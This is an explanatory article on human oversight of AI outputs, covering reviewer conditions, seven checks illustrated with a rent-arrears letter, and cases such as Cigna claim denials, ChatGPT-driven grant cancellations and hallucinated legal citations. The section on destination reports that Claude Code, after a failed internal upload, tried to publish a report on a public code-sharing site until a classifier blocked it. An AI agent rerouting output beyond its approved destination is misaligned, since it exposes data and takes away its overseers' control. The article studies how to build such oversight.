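# Human oversight of AI outputs: what a reviewer must be able to see, inspect, stop and correct

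## What makes human oversight of an AI output meaningful?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. How much a reviewer's approval means depends on what the reviewer was able to check. Hospitals, banks, employers and government offices rely on oversight as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the law classes as high-risk. The problem is older than AI, and researchers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have studied for decades how well a person can supervise a machine that works most of the time.

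ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported, for example, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the procedures Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient files. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Patients have sued, and *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) describes their case and similar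 ones against UnitedHealth and Humana. The claims in all these suits are allegations.

Cigna's software was a list of rules, far simpler than a modern AI model, but a doctor who signs without seeing the patient's file is in the same position with both. One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no documented deficiency before the test, although a deficiency is hard to document without one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

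An AI output is anything an AI system produces that people may use or that takes effect, such as a text, an image, a score, a recommendation, a piece of code or an action. Human oversight means that a person monitors these outputs and intervenes in them to reduce harm. The reviewer is the person whose job is to inspect an output and decide whether anyone may use it. The review point is the moment when the reviewer sees the output, before or after it takes effect. At Cigna the review point came before the refusal went out, so a doctor could in principle still have stopped a wrong one, but she had nothing to judge it by.

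*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a technical paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), calls oversight "meaningful" if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than being a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. The EDPS supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, but the paper is expressly not a legal interpretation. The paper reserves "effective" for involvement with a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The two definitions are close, and other writers treat the words as synonyms. Both define good oversight by its results, which an organisation learns only afterwards, if at all, but someone setting up a review needs to know which conditions produce those results.

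### Single outputs, running systems and aggregate results

People can oversee the same AI system more or less closely. With a human "in the loop", a reviewer approves each output before anyone uses it. A human "on the loop" has a less direct role, watching the system while it runs and stepping in only when something looks wrong. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the record by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues of a 2025 research seminar in Germany, includes a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg adds examination after an affected person contests a result. She also notes that monitoring may cover every output or only a sample. In an audit, people examine results in bulk, often long after the individual decisions.

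These arrangements catch different errors. For example, a bank employee who approves loan refusals one by one can notice that the system misread a payslip, but not that it refuses one group more often than another at the same income, because no single file contains that pattern. An auditor with six months of decisions can find the pattern, but too late for the people the bank has already refused.

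*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a framework with three layers, illustrated with examples from hospital radiology. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a system designer checks the tool for drift (a change in its accuracy over time) across many scans and retrains it if necessary. In the compliance layer, a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering retraining based on patient reports. People in different layers have to communicate, because a radiologist who keeps seeing the same false alarm can overrule it for her own patients, but someone else must repair the tool or suspend its use.

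Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight more narrowly. They hold that monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions are extra duties an overseer may have, not part of oversight itself. The wider definition seems more useful here, because a reviewer who corrects the same mistake every morning protects that morning's patients but leaves the cause in place. The wider definition also allows for other ways to oversee a system when people can't review single outputs, which Gaube and colleagues concede may be the case for systems in which many AI components act and interact.

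Organisations can also want different things from the person they appoint. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last:

- Handover: the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For this he needs to know what is going on at the moment of the switch.
- Error detection: the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, on whether this person can detect them, and on whether the available remedy works.
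- Synergy: the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone.

Detecting errors is not enough to produce synergy between a reviewer and an AI tool. A radiologist who overrules the tool whenever she feels a doubt may catch most of its mistakes but discard so many correct findings that she does worse than the tool alone. An evaluation of oversight that counts only the errors caught will miss this harm.

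### What the reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues give the conditions for effective oversight that a definition by results leaves out. They argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person is effective in oversight if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues exclude pseudo-options, which only seem to have an effect, such as a broken stop button or an objection in an office where objections have no effect by default. An option that is real but costly, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as causal power.

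Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. This knowledge need not be perfect. Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion, intoxication or boredom can prevent this. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails this condition however good the screens are. Having fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the interests of those affected. A racist overseeing a university's admissions software could have full knowledge and control and use both to make the results worse.

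These conditions come in degrees. "Effective" means effective enough for the context, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. They define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that a reviewer without knowledge or power is not morally responsible for an error she let through, even if her name is on it. Gaube and colleagues worry about such arrangements, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so.

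To meet these conditions, an organisation designing a review has to supply evidence, time, and the power to stop and correct. Evidence is the part of epistemic access that the organisation can give the reviewer directly, and the power to stop and correct is causal power. Time is not a separate condition, but the others depend on it. Sterz and colleagues observe that a person with only seconds to react may never reach sufficient knowledge, and that if the override is available for only a split second, she may not manage to press it. Gaube and colleagues make this dependence clearer by breaking monitoring into steps. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. An organisation can make all the relevant information available and still leave the overseer too little time to notice it.

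### Why none of the three can go

Reviewing a system's outputs is worthwhile if it makes the wrong ones less likely to take effect, and does so because they are wrong. Let *w* be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops and *r* the share of right outputs that she stops. The reviewer distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones only to the extent that *w* is larger than *r*.

If a reviewer sees nothing that differs between right and wrong outputs, she will reject both at the same rate, so *w* equals *r*. If she approves everything, both are zero. If she grows suspicious and rejects one output in ten, she stops a tenth of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the right ones. She will occasionally prevent harm, but only by luck. For example, a Cigna doctor who had refused to sign every tenth denial would have spared some patients a wrong bill without judging any of the cases.

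Evidence doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to use it. A Canadian immigration refusal from 2026 shows how such a review might look from outside. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026), crediting the Toronto Star, reports that the refusal letter described the applicant, a biomedical researcher, as someone who wired control circuits and built robot panels, work she had never done or mentioned in her application. A disclaimer on the letter disclosed the use of generative AI and stated that an officer had verified all the generated content. Comparing the letter with the application would have exposed the mistake, so either nobody compared them or somebody did and sent the letter anyway. Haste is only a possible explanation. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, an immigration lawyer cites internal figures of under two minutes per application, but those figures are for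 temporary visas, and this applicant had applied for permanent residence. The immigration department said that officers may not use generative AI when they decide an application.

Meaningful oversight requires the power to change or stop outputs. Without it, a reviewer may know exactly which outputs are wrong while all of them still go through. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not alter how the algorithm was applied.

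Someone in an oversight arrangement must be able to stop or correct an output, but not every reviewer needs that power. Many useful inspectors cannot stop anything themselves; they write reports that other people act on. Their findings have an effect only if they reach someone with that power while there is still something to correct.

### Competence and motivation

Each of the three requirements is necessary, but even together they are not sufficient. A layperson with the complete scan, enough time and the authority to overrule the software still cannot tell whether the scan shows a haemorrhage. Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list because it roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. That works for a philosophical definition, but less well for an organisation that has bought a good review screen and believes this gives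 its staff epistemic access. The screen supplies information, but staff need training and experience to interpret it.

The other gap is motivation, which corresponds to fitting intentions. The EDPS's example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income and sent out debt notices. By the EDPS's account, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without proper review. Blaming the character of the staff would be too simple. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also cites, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out.

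The work itself can also reduce a reviewer's motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer to read them all. Many tried to check every test and found this approach ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they asked for information about how the system reached its grades, but also for a clear account of their own role, a contribution that mattered, and colleagues to consult. These are the reported experiences of a small group and provide little evidence of how many errors such reviewers miss. They suggest, however, that willingness to look carefully depends on how an employer designs the job as well as on whom it hires.

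Automation bias and approval fatigue can undermine a review even when the reviewer is able and willing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Experiments have found it in experienced professionals. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely with systems that are usually right, because reviewers can then reasonably spend their time on other things. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar approval prompts, which are requests to allow a single action by an agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as files, email or a command line.

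## What should a reviewer check before an AI output is used?

Seven checks cover most of what goes wrong with a text or an image: accuracy, context, source rights, tone, privacy, bias and destination. An output can be correct in every detail and still do harm, for example by reaching the wrong people. The checks overlap, and a short internal summary may need only two or three of them.

Suppose a housing association asks an AI tool to write to a tenant, Mrs Marsh, about unpaid rent. The draft is headed "Final warning" above a photograph of her building. It gives her debt as three months' rent at £620 a month, £1,960 in all, mentions her recent stay in hospital, and cites a court decision as proof that the association can evict her. The tool has already filled in the recipient field. An employee must decide whether to send the letter.

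### Accuracy

The employee can catch one mistake from the letter alone, because three times £620 is £1,860. She needs the rent account to see that Mrs Marsh paid £300 towards the second month and so owes £1,560. The court decision exists, but the employee has to read it to learn that it concerns the lease of a shop and has no bearing on Mrs Marsh's flat.

The Government of British Columbia, in *How to review generative AI outputs*, asks its staff to verify names, dates, numbers, quotations and references to laws against primary sources such as official websites and original documents. Checking a cited source takes several steps, and many people stop after the first:

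1. Look the source up in a database that is independent of the AI tool. A link in the output is not enough, because it may lead nowhere or to an unrelated page.
2. Compare the title, the date and the author or court with the citation.
3. Find every quoted sentence in the source.
4. Read the passage around it and decide whether it supports the claim.
5. Make sure the source still holds. A higher court may have overturned a decision, or a legislature may have amended a law.

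People skip these steps in all sorts of documents, including a report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government, but the best records come from the courts, where opposing lawyers check citations and judges write about what they find. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinations, which are false statements or sources that an AI model has made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his count had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Eleven months earlier it was 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Most cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

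New cases are arriving more slowly, however. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He mainly credits better AI tools, and he doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem given how many cases courts handle. He may be right about the invented cases that courts notice, but the database can't include those nobody noticed, and many lower courts never publish their decisions. For this reason, the barrister Matthew Lee has said that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg". His British tracker reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October (Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

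In a British case from October 2026, a second prosecutor had confirmed a decision whose written record cited an invented source. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) draws on the judgment and on reporting by the Guardian. In April, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue the prosecution of a boy, now 14, over something he allegedly did at 11. Her record cited a case called *R v J* three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. In October the CPS sent the record to the boy's lawyers, who found that *R v J* did not exist.

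The prosecutor explained that she had meant a House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that her legal propositions weren't in that decision either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. They did not mention AI. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI-generated answer in a web search, while the CPS attributed it to legal research on the internet. CPS policy already required human checks for accuracy.

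Errors of this kind are also hard to remove once they are in a file. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes two invented authorities in a document the CPS prepared to oppose a claim. Junior counsel carried them into the next document, and nobody spotted them when the court considered whether to let the case proceed. A lawyer who sees a citation in a colleague's work may reasonably assume that the colleague looked it up, so each reuse makes the citation seem more reliable even though nobody has checked it.

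Looking up a citation proves only that the source exists. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains this limit for the free lookup service of the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. The service can check a brief's citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flag those it can't find, but someone has to read each case carefully to see whether it supports the point. A lawyer who knows the client has to catch subtler mistakes, such as conceding a point the client didn't need to give up.

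*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained that the other side's brief relied on made-up quotations and made-up statements of the law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations. The corrected version he filed the next day removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit sees a wider shift toward such errors, observing in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A falling count of invented cases is therefore weak evidence that AI-assisted filings are becoming accurate.

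### Context

Two weeks before the AI tool drafted the letter, Mrs Marsh phoned a housing officer and agreed with him or her to pay off the debt at £100 a month. The officer put a note in her file. The tool received the list of rent charges but not the note. The employee could correct the sum, delete the court decision and send an accurate letter that still broke the association's promise.

Missing context is hard to find by reading the output, because nothing in the text marks where a fact is missing. The reviewer has to start from the input. She lists what the system received and what a careful person would consult before making the same decision, then compares the two. It also helps to ask which single fact would reverse the conclusion, and then look for it. For a rent letter, this might be a payment plan, a disputed repair or a death.

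American officials skipped all of these checks in 2025, when they used ChatGPT to help choose which National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to cancel. Judge Colleen McMahon of the Southern District of New York (2026) described the process in her opinion. NEH staff had already rated their grants for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. An employee of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, then took grants that the staff had marked as having no connection and pasted the short description of each into ChatGPT. He asked it to say in under 120 characters whether the grant related "at all" to DEI. An exhibit list from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which sued over the cancellations, gives the number of descriptions as 1,162.

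He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. His colleague testified that neither of them had looked at the grant applications. ChatGPT gave the DEI label to a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the description mentioned insight into Jewish thought. PBS reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* that an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union received the same label. The NEH cancelled more than 1,400 grants in all.

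In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional. She found "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE employees had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense, the Miami Herald reported in *DOGE slammed by judge for AI use in cutting $100 million*. The missing applications were only part of the problem. A senior NEH official testified that DOGE also targeted grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, and the judge objected to cancelling grants on the basis of race, religion and similar characteristics. Better context would not have made that aim lawful, but it would have shown a reviewer that many of the one-line reasons had little to do with the projects.

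### Source rights

The photograph above Mrs Marsh's letter comes from the association's shared drive. A photographer took it for a brochure and licensed it for that brochure only. It looks like any other picture of a building, so the employee would have to check the licence to learn that she may not use it.

To check source rights, a reviewer identifies the images, music, code and distinctive passages in the output, finds out where they came from and who may own them, and reads the licence or contract. If the system generated the material itself, she can search for close matches, because models sometimes reproduce works from their training data. She checks confidentiality terms separately. For example, a company may hold a supplier's price list under an agreement that forbids sharing it, and a summary of the list can break that agreement even if it doesn't copy a sentence.

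Using generated material carries a legal risk, but the law is unsettled. In 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled against Suno, an American company whose tool generates songs from short written instructions. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued over six sample compositions. The court found that the training, the model itself and the generated songs all infringed copyright. It reasoned that a model contains a copy of a work if people can extract the original from it, much as a compressed music file does. A British court had taken the opposite view of models in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

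The Munich ruling concerns the company that made the tool, so it leaves open what a customer who publishes such a song in good faith would owe. In the United States, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused in September 2026 to broaden a provision on copyright information, such as an author's name attached to a work. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomes the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Rights holders have kept suing. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month. A reviewer can't settle these legal questions, but she can keep a record of where the material came from and refuse to publish a close match until a lawyer has seen it.

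### Tone

To judge the tone of a letter, the employee needs to know who will read it, what has already passed between the two sides, and what the reader should do next. "Final warning" would be a fair heading for a fourth letter, but Mrs Marsh has never had a warning before and may read it as the start of an eviction. The association wants her to telephone, and she may be less likely to do so if she is frightened. Reading the draft aloud as if to her is a quick way to check the tone. If the output is written on someone else's behalf, the reviewer also has to ask that person whether they accept the words as their own.

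*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the case in England of Jerome Gibson, who had pleaded guilty to offences including grievous bodily harm and a threat with a blade. A police officer uploaded the victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot and asked for a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected the victim. He told the tool to aim for the highest sentence and to write something that would "make a judge or reader weep". The statement drew on things the victim had really said, but the Court of Appeal remarked that it read like an exercise in rhetoric or advocacy.

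The sentencing judge noticed this and relied on only a few facts from the interview, including that Gibson had worn a balaclava. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal therefore held that the statement had not increased Gibson's 44-month sentence, but it called the officer's conduct "deplorable". The officer's force has removed him from frontline duties and is investigating him.

The judge caught the problem from the text because the officer had asked for something so extreme. If the officer had asked for a slightly more moving version, the statement might have passed. Comparing the statement with the interview or asking the victim would have exposed the change of tone. Dolan and Hill note that police officers may properly write statements for witnesses, as long as the contents reflect the witness's own uninfluenced account and the witness has read or heard the statement and adopted it as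 true. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a search of published judgments linked at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, including this one, to undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

### Privacy

The same officer had put a crime victim's interview into Copilot, a commercial AI tool. The court's criticism was about the evidence he produced. Whether the upload also breached the victim's privacy depends on the terms under which his force used Copilot. A reader of the finished statement could not have known about the upload, so a privacy check has to cover what people put into the system as well as what came out.

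The reviewer asks which documents the user uploaded, whether the organisation's agreement with the supplier allows those uploads, and who could later obtain the documents. Users may have less legal protection than they expect. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports a New York federal court's ruling that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, so they lack the protection from disclosure that a client's conversations with a lawyer have.

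In the output, the reviewer marks every detail that identifies a person or reveals something internal and asks whether this recipient needs it. British Columbia warns its staff that names of real people, project codes, file names and folder paths can appear in a response even when they use the version of Copilot with enterprise data protection. The tool found Mrs Marsh's hospital stay in the case notes. The detail is true and explains why she fell behind, but she doesn't need the association to tell her about it, and anyone else who opens the envelope will learn it too. The photograph shows a neighbour at her window, which a text search would not find.

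### Bias

When a system describes two similar people differently, the bias is much harder to notice than an insulting remark about a group if each description seems reasonable by itself. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, measured such differences using real care records. Under the definition he used, called counterfactual fairness, a system treats a person fairly if its output would be the same if only a characteristic such as the person's gender were different.

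Rickman started with descriptions of older people's needs that social workers for a London local authority had written between 2010 and 2020. He discarded texts that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. A language model then rewrote each remaining text with the gender swapped. Rickman kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, apart from gendered words like "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024, and the older BART and T5 served as benchmarks.

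Gemma used terms for physical health about 5 percent more often in the summaries about men than in those about women (15,065 times versus 14,391), and terms for mental health about 8 percent more often (3,623 versus 3,351). The gap was far larger for some single words. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 for women, and 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled" referred to men. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. It described a woman with an identical record as independent despite her limitations and able to maintain her personal care. Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of the measures.

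A social worker who saw only the woman's summary would have no reason to object to it. Checking for invented facts would not have helped much, because Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms across all the summaries. Gemma mostly left out details about women or described their details more vaguely. Rickman argues that because councils allocate care according to need, such summaries could lead to women receiving less care.

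The study did not test that last step. It counted words and compared texts, but no social worker made a decision based on them. The records were short and came from one authority, and both newer models were small and are now more than two years old. The result also does not mean that Llama 3 is fair in general, since Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia articles. The study does show, however, that a reviewer can read every summary carefully and still miss a difference that appears when she compares two versions side by side.

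Later accounts of the study also show that citations of real work can contain errors. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 paper, uses the study to argue that choosing a model is itself a clinical decision, which seems fair. But the paper also says Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Neither "emotional" nor "anxious" is among the words that Rickman found to differ significantly in Gemma's summaries. The old BART model used "emotional" more for women, and it used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

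To check Mrs Marsh's letter for bias, the employee would need to see the letters sent to other tenants with the same debt and payment history. If one of them, a Mr Cole, received a friendly invitation to telephone and no mention of eviction, she might find each letter acceptable on its own but would need an explanation for the difference. She could also rerun the request several times with only the name changed, because the wording may vary between runs even when the name stays the same. Few employees can do this for every letter, so it is better suited to someone who oversees the tool across many cases, which Gaube and colleagues call the systemic layer.

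### Destination

The tool has addressed the letter to "Elm Court residents", a mailing list of all 64 households in the building. If the employee corrects everything else and sends it, Mrs Marsh's neighbours will learn about her debt and her stay in hospital, although the same text would have been harmless in her file.

An agent can change where it sends an output if its first attempt fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident involving Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a separate automated check that blocks actions it rates as too risky. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next.

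The incident was a near miss, and the only account of it is a few lines from the company that sells the product, but the failure is easy to understand. Both actions would have made the report available to its intended readers, and a person who had read and approved it would have found the same text in either place. Approving a report's content does not specify where else an agent may put it.

To check where an output will go, the reviewer looks up who is on the mailing list or can read the folder, rather than relying on its name, and compares those people with the intended recipients. She also looks for automatic recipients, such as another program that will act on a score. Her approval should cover only that destination, so that an agent has to ask again before it uses another.

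The University of Leeds' *Using AI outputs* makes the person who generated an output responsible for checking it, and requires anyone who later wants to reuse it to check it again. This is sensible, because a colleague who approved a rough internal summary may never have considered whether it was fit for a press release.

### Checklists and automation

Published checklists include much of what a reviewer should check. British Columbia's guide tells staff to check accuracy, tone, audience, bias, personal or internal details, and whether the response fully answers the question. It notes that AI tools cannot guarantee original outputs but includes no separate copyright check. It also recommends looking for missing context but doesn't explain how to find facts the system never received. To check for bias, staff are to consider whether the output presents some identities more positively than others.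 This works for a text about several groups, but not for a summary of one person's care needs, because there is nothing to compare.

The CAUL OER Collective's *Evaluating and Refining Outputs*, a textbook chapter for Australian lawyers, covers accuracy more fully. Its checks include whether the law is current and from the right jurisdiction, whether terms keep the same meaning throughout, and whether any necessary provision or counterargument is missing. It also recommends reading a document from the conclusion backwards, which makes contradictions easier to see. However, its bias check concerns the balance between legal arguments, so it would not catch unequal treatment of two clients. Both lists are useful, but neither requires the reviewer to open Mrs Marsh's mailing list.

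Each of the seven checks on the letter depends at least partly on something outside it:

| Check | Record outside the letter | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rent account, full text of the court decision | Recalculate the sum, look up the citation |
| Context | Notes of calls and agreements | List files that the tool did not receive |
| Source rights | The photographer's licence | Search for matching images and passages |
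| Tone | Earlier letters to Mrs Marsh | Flag threatening phrases |
| Privacy | Uploaded documents, supplier's terms | Find names, account numbers and health terms |
| Bias | Letters to tenants in the same position | Produce swapped versions and compare them |
| Destination | Members of the mailing list | Compare the recipients with an approved list |

Software is most reliable when the organisation already holds the right answer in a form a program can read, such as a balance or a list of approved recipients. Software can find the payment plan only if somebody recorded the telephone call. It can find the word "hospital" far more easily than it can judge whether Mrs Marsh would mind seeing that word in a letter.

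Using another AI tool to check the output helps only if that tool consults the records. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent even in leading legal research products, which search a legal database before they answer. Newer versions may do better, but Charlotin's entries for April 2026 still list LexisNexis products or CoCounsel, both sold to lawyers, as the AI tool used for some filings with invented cases.

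Automated bias checks can themselves be biased. Rickman considered three programs that score how positive a text is, and first tested them on the original records and gender-swapped copies. One program gave significantly different scores to texts that differed only in gender, so he dropped it. Without this test, he might have attributed the program's bias to the summarising models.

Checking the destination is more promising, because a program can often look up whether a location is public. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether an agent is about to publish code to a public, private or trusted location. In the company's own experiment, the classifier also caught far more dangerous commands than people answering approval prompts. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, because the classifier can be wrong.

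## What evidence must a reviewer be able to see?

The employee checking Mrs Marsh's letter can find the missing £300 only if her screen shows the rent account or where to find it. The review's designer has to choose which evidence to show her, and no single kind is enough for every check.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Which facts the system had | Whether it used them correctly |
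| The sources used | Whether a passage supports a claim | Whether better sources contradict it |
| A record of actions | What an agent did, and in what order | Whether the user wanted it |
| The expected effect | What will change after approval | Side effects that nobody predicted |
| Measured error rates | How often similar outputs were wrong | Whether this output is wrong |
| Stated uncertainty | Which outputs to inspect first | Whether the system's confidence is justified |

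Error rates help a reviewer decide where to look. Suppose the housing association checks 100 letters and finds that its tool miscalculated the debt in 3 of them. The employee then knows that the sums are worth checking, but she still has to open the rent account to find out whether Mrs Marsh's debt is correct. The rate may also be wrong for Mrs Marsh's case if none of the 100 tenants had a payment plan.

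Stated uncertainty is a figure such as "90 percent certain" that a system attaches to its own output. It is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the outputs with that figure are right. The people who checked AI grading for Faas and colleagues asked for such figures, and one of them wanted to check the least certain grades first. This is a sensible use, but people also treat a high figure as a reason to agree. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The researchers balanced the claims so that wrong verdicts carried a high certainty figure as often as right ones. Participants still used 63 percent of the verdicts with high certainty and only 47 percent of those with low certainty.

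### When an explanation makes checking easier

A reviewer can verify an answer using evidence that would look different if the answer were wrong. The rent account passes this test because it would not list a £300 payment if Mrs Marsh had paid nothing. An explanation from the AI tool may fail it. "Mrs Marsh owes £1,860 because she missed three payments of £620" is clear and its arithmetic is right, but it is false. The tool could write the same sentence about a tenant who really had paid nothing.

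Contrary to researchers' hopes, most early experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong answers, and some found that they increased it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations in those experiments had been too much work to check. Someone who has to read a whole passage to check an explanation might as well answer the question herself, or accept the AI's answer and save the effort.

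The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits and a simulated AI that named the right exit 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only its answer. Others also saw a highlighted line from the start to the exit, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the line made no difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance because following a line is much easier than searching a maze of that size. In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

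A small inequality captures most of this account. Suppose a reviewer believes that an answer is wrong with probability *p*, that missing the error would cost her *L*, and that a check costs her *c* and would reveal any error. Checking is worth her while if

*c* < *p* × *L*

The highlighted line lowers *c*, and higher pay raises *L*. But an explanation can also lower the reviewer's estimate of *p* without making the check easier. If a missed error would lose her ten minutes and she thinks one answer in five is wrong, she should be willing to spend up to two minutes on a check. If a fluent explanation persuades her that only one in twenty is wrong, she will spend at most 30 seconds, even if the explanation is nonsense.

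The mazes are a favourable case because the researchers designed the explanations so that an error appears as a line through a wall. Few explanations of a medical or legal text show errors as clearly.

### Source passages and AI explanations

Later experiments used language models, which explain their answers even without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an AI answer. Participants agreed with wrong answers 78 percent of the time when the answers came alone. Adding an explanation raised this to 83 percent, while adding three links to sources lowered it to 68 percent. With both, it was 77 percent.

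Explanations also raised agreement with right answers, from 67 to 78 percent, so they were not simply harmful. But participants rejected wrong answers more often than right ones only when they had links. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which explains the low scores.

Participants opened a link only 22 to 28 percent of the time, so the links may have helped partly just by being there. That would be worrying in practice, where links may not lead to real and relevant pages as they did in this experiment. A lawyer who trusts a citation because it is there would have no more protection against a fabricated one than the lawyers in Charlotin's database had.

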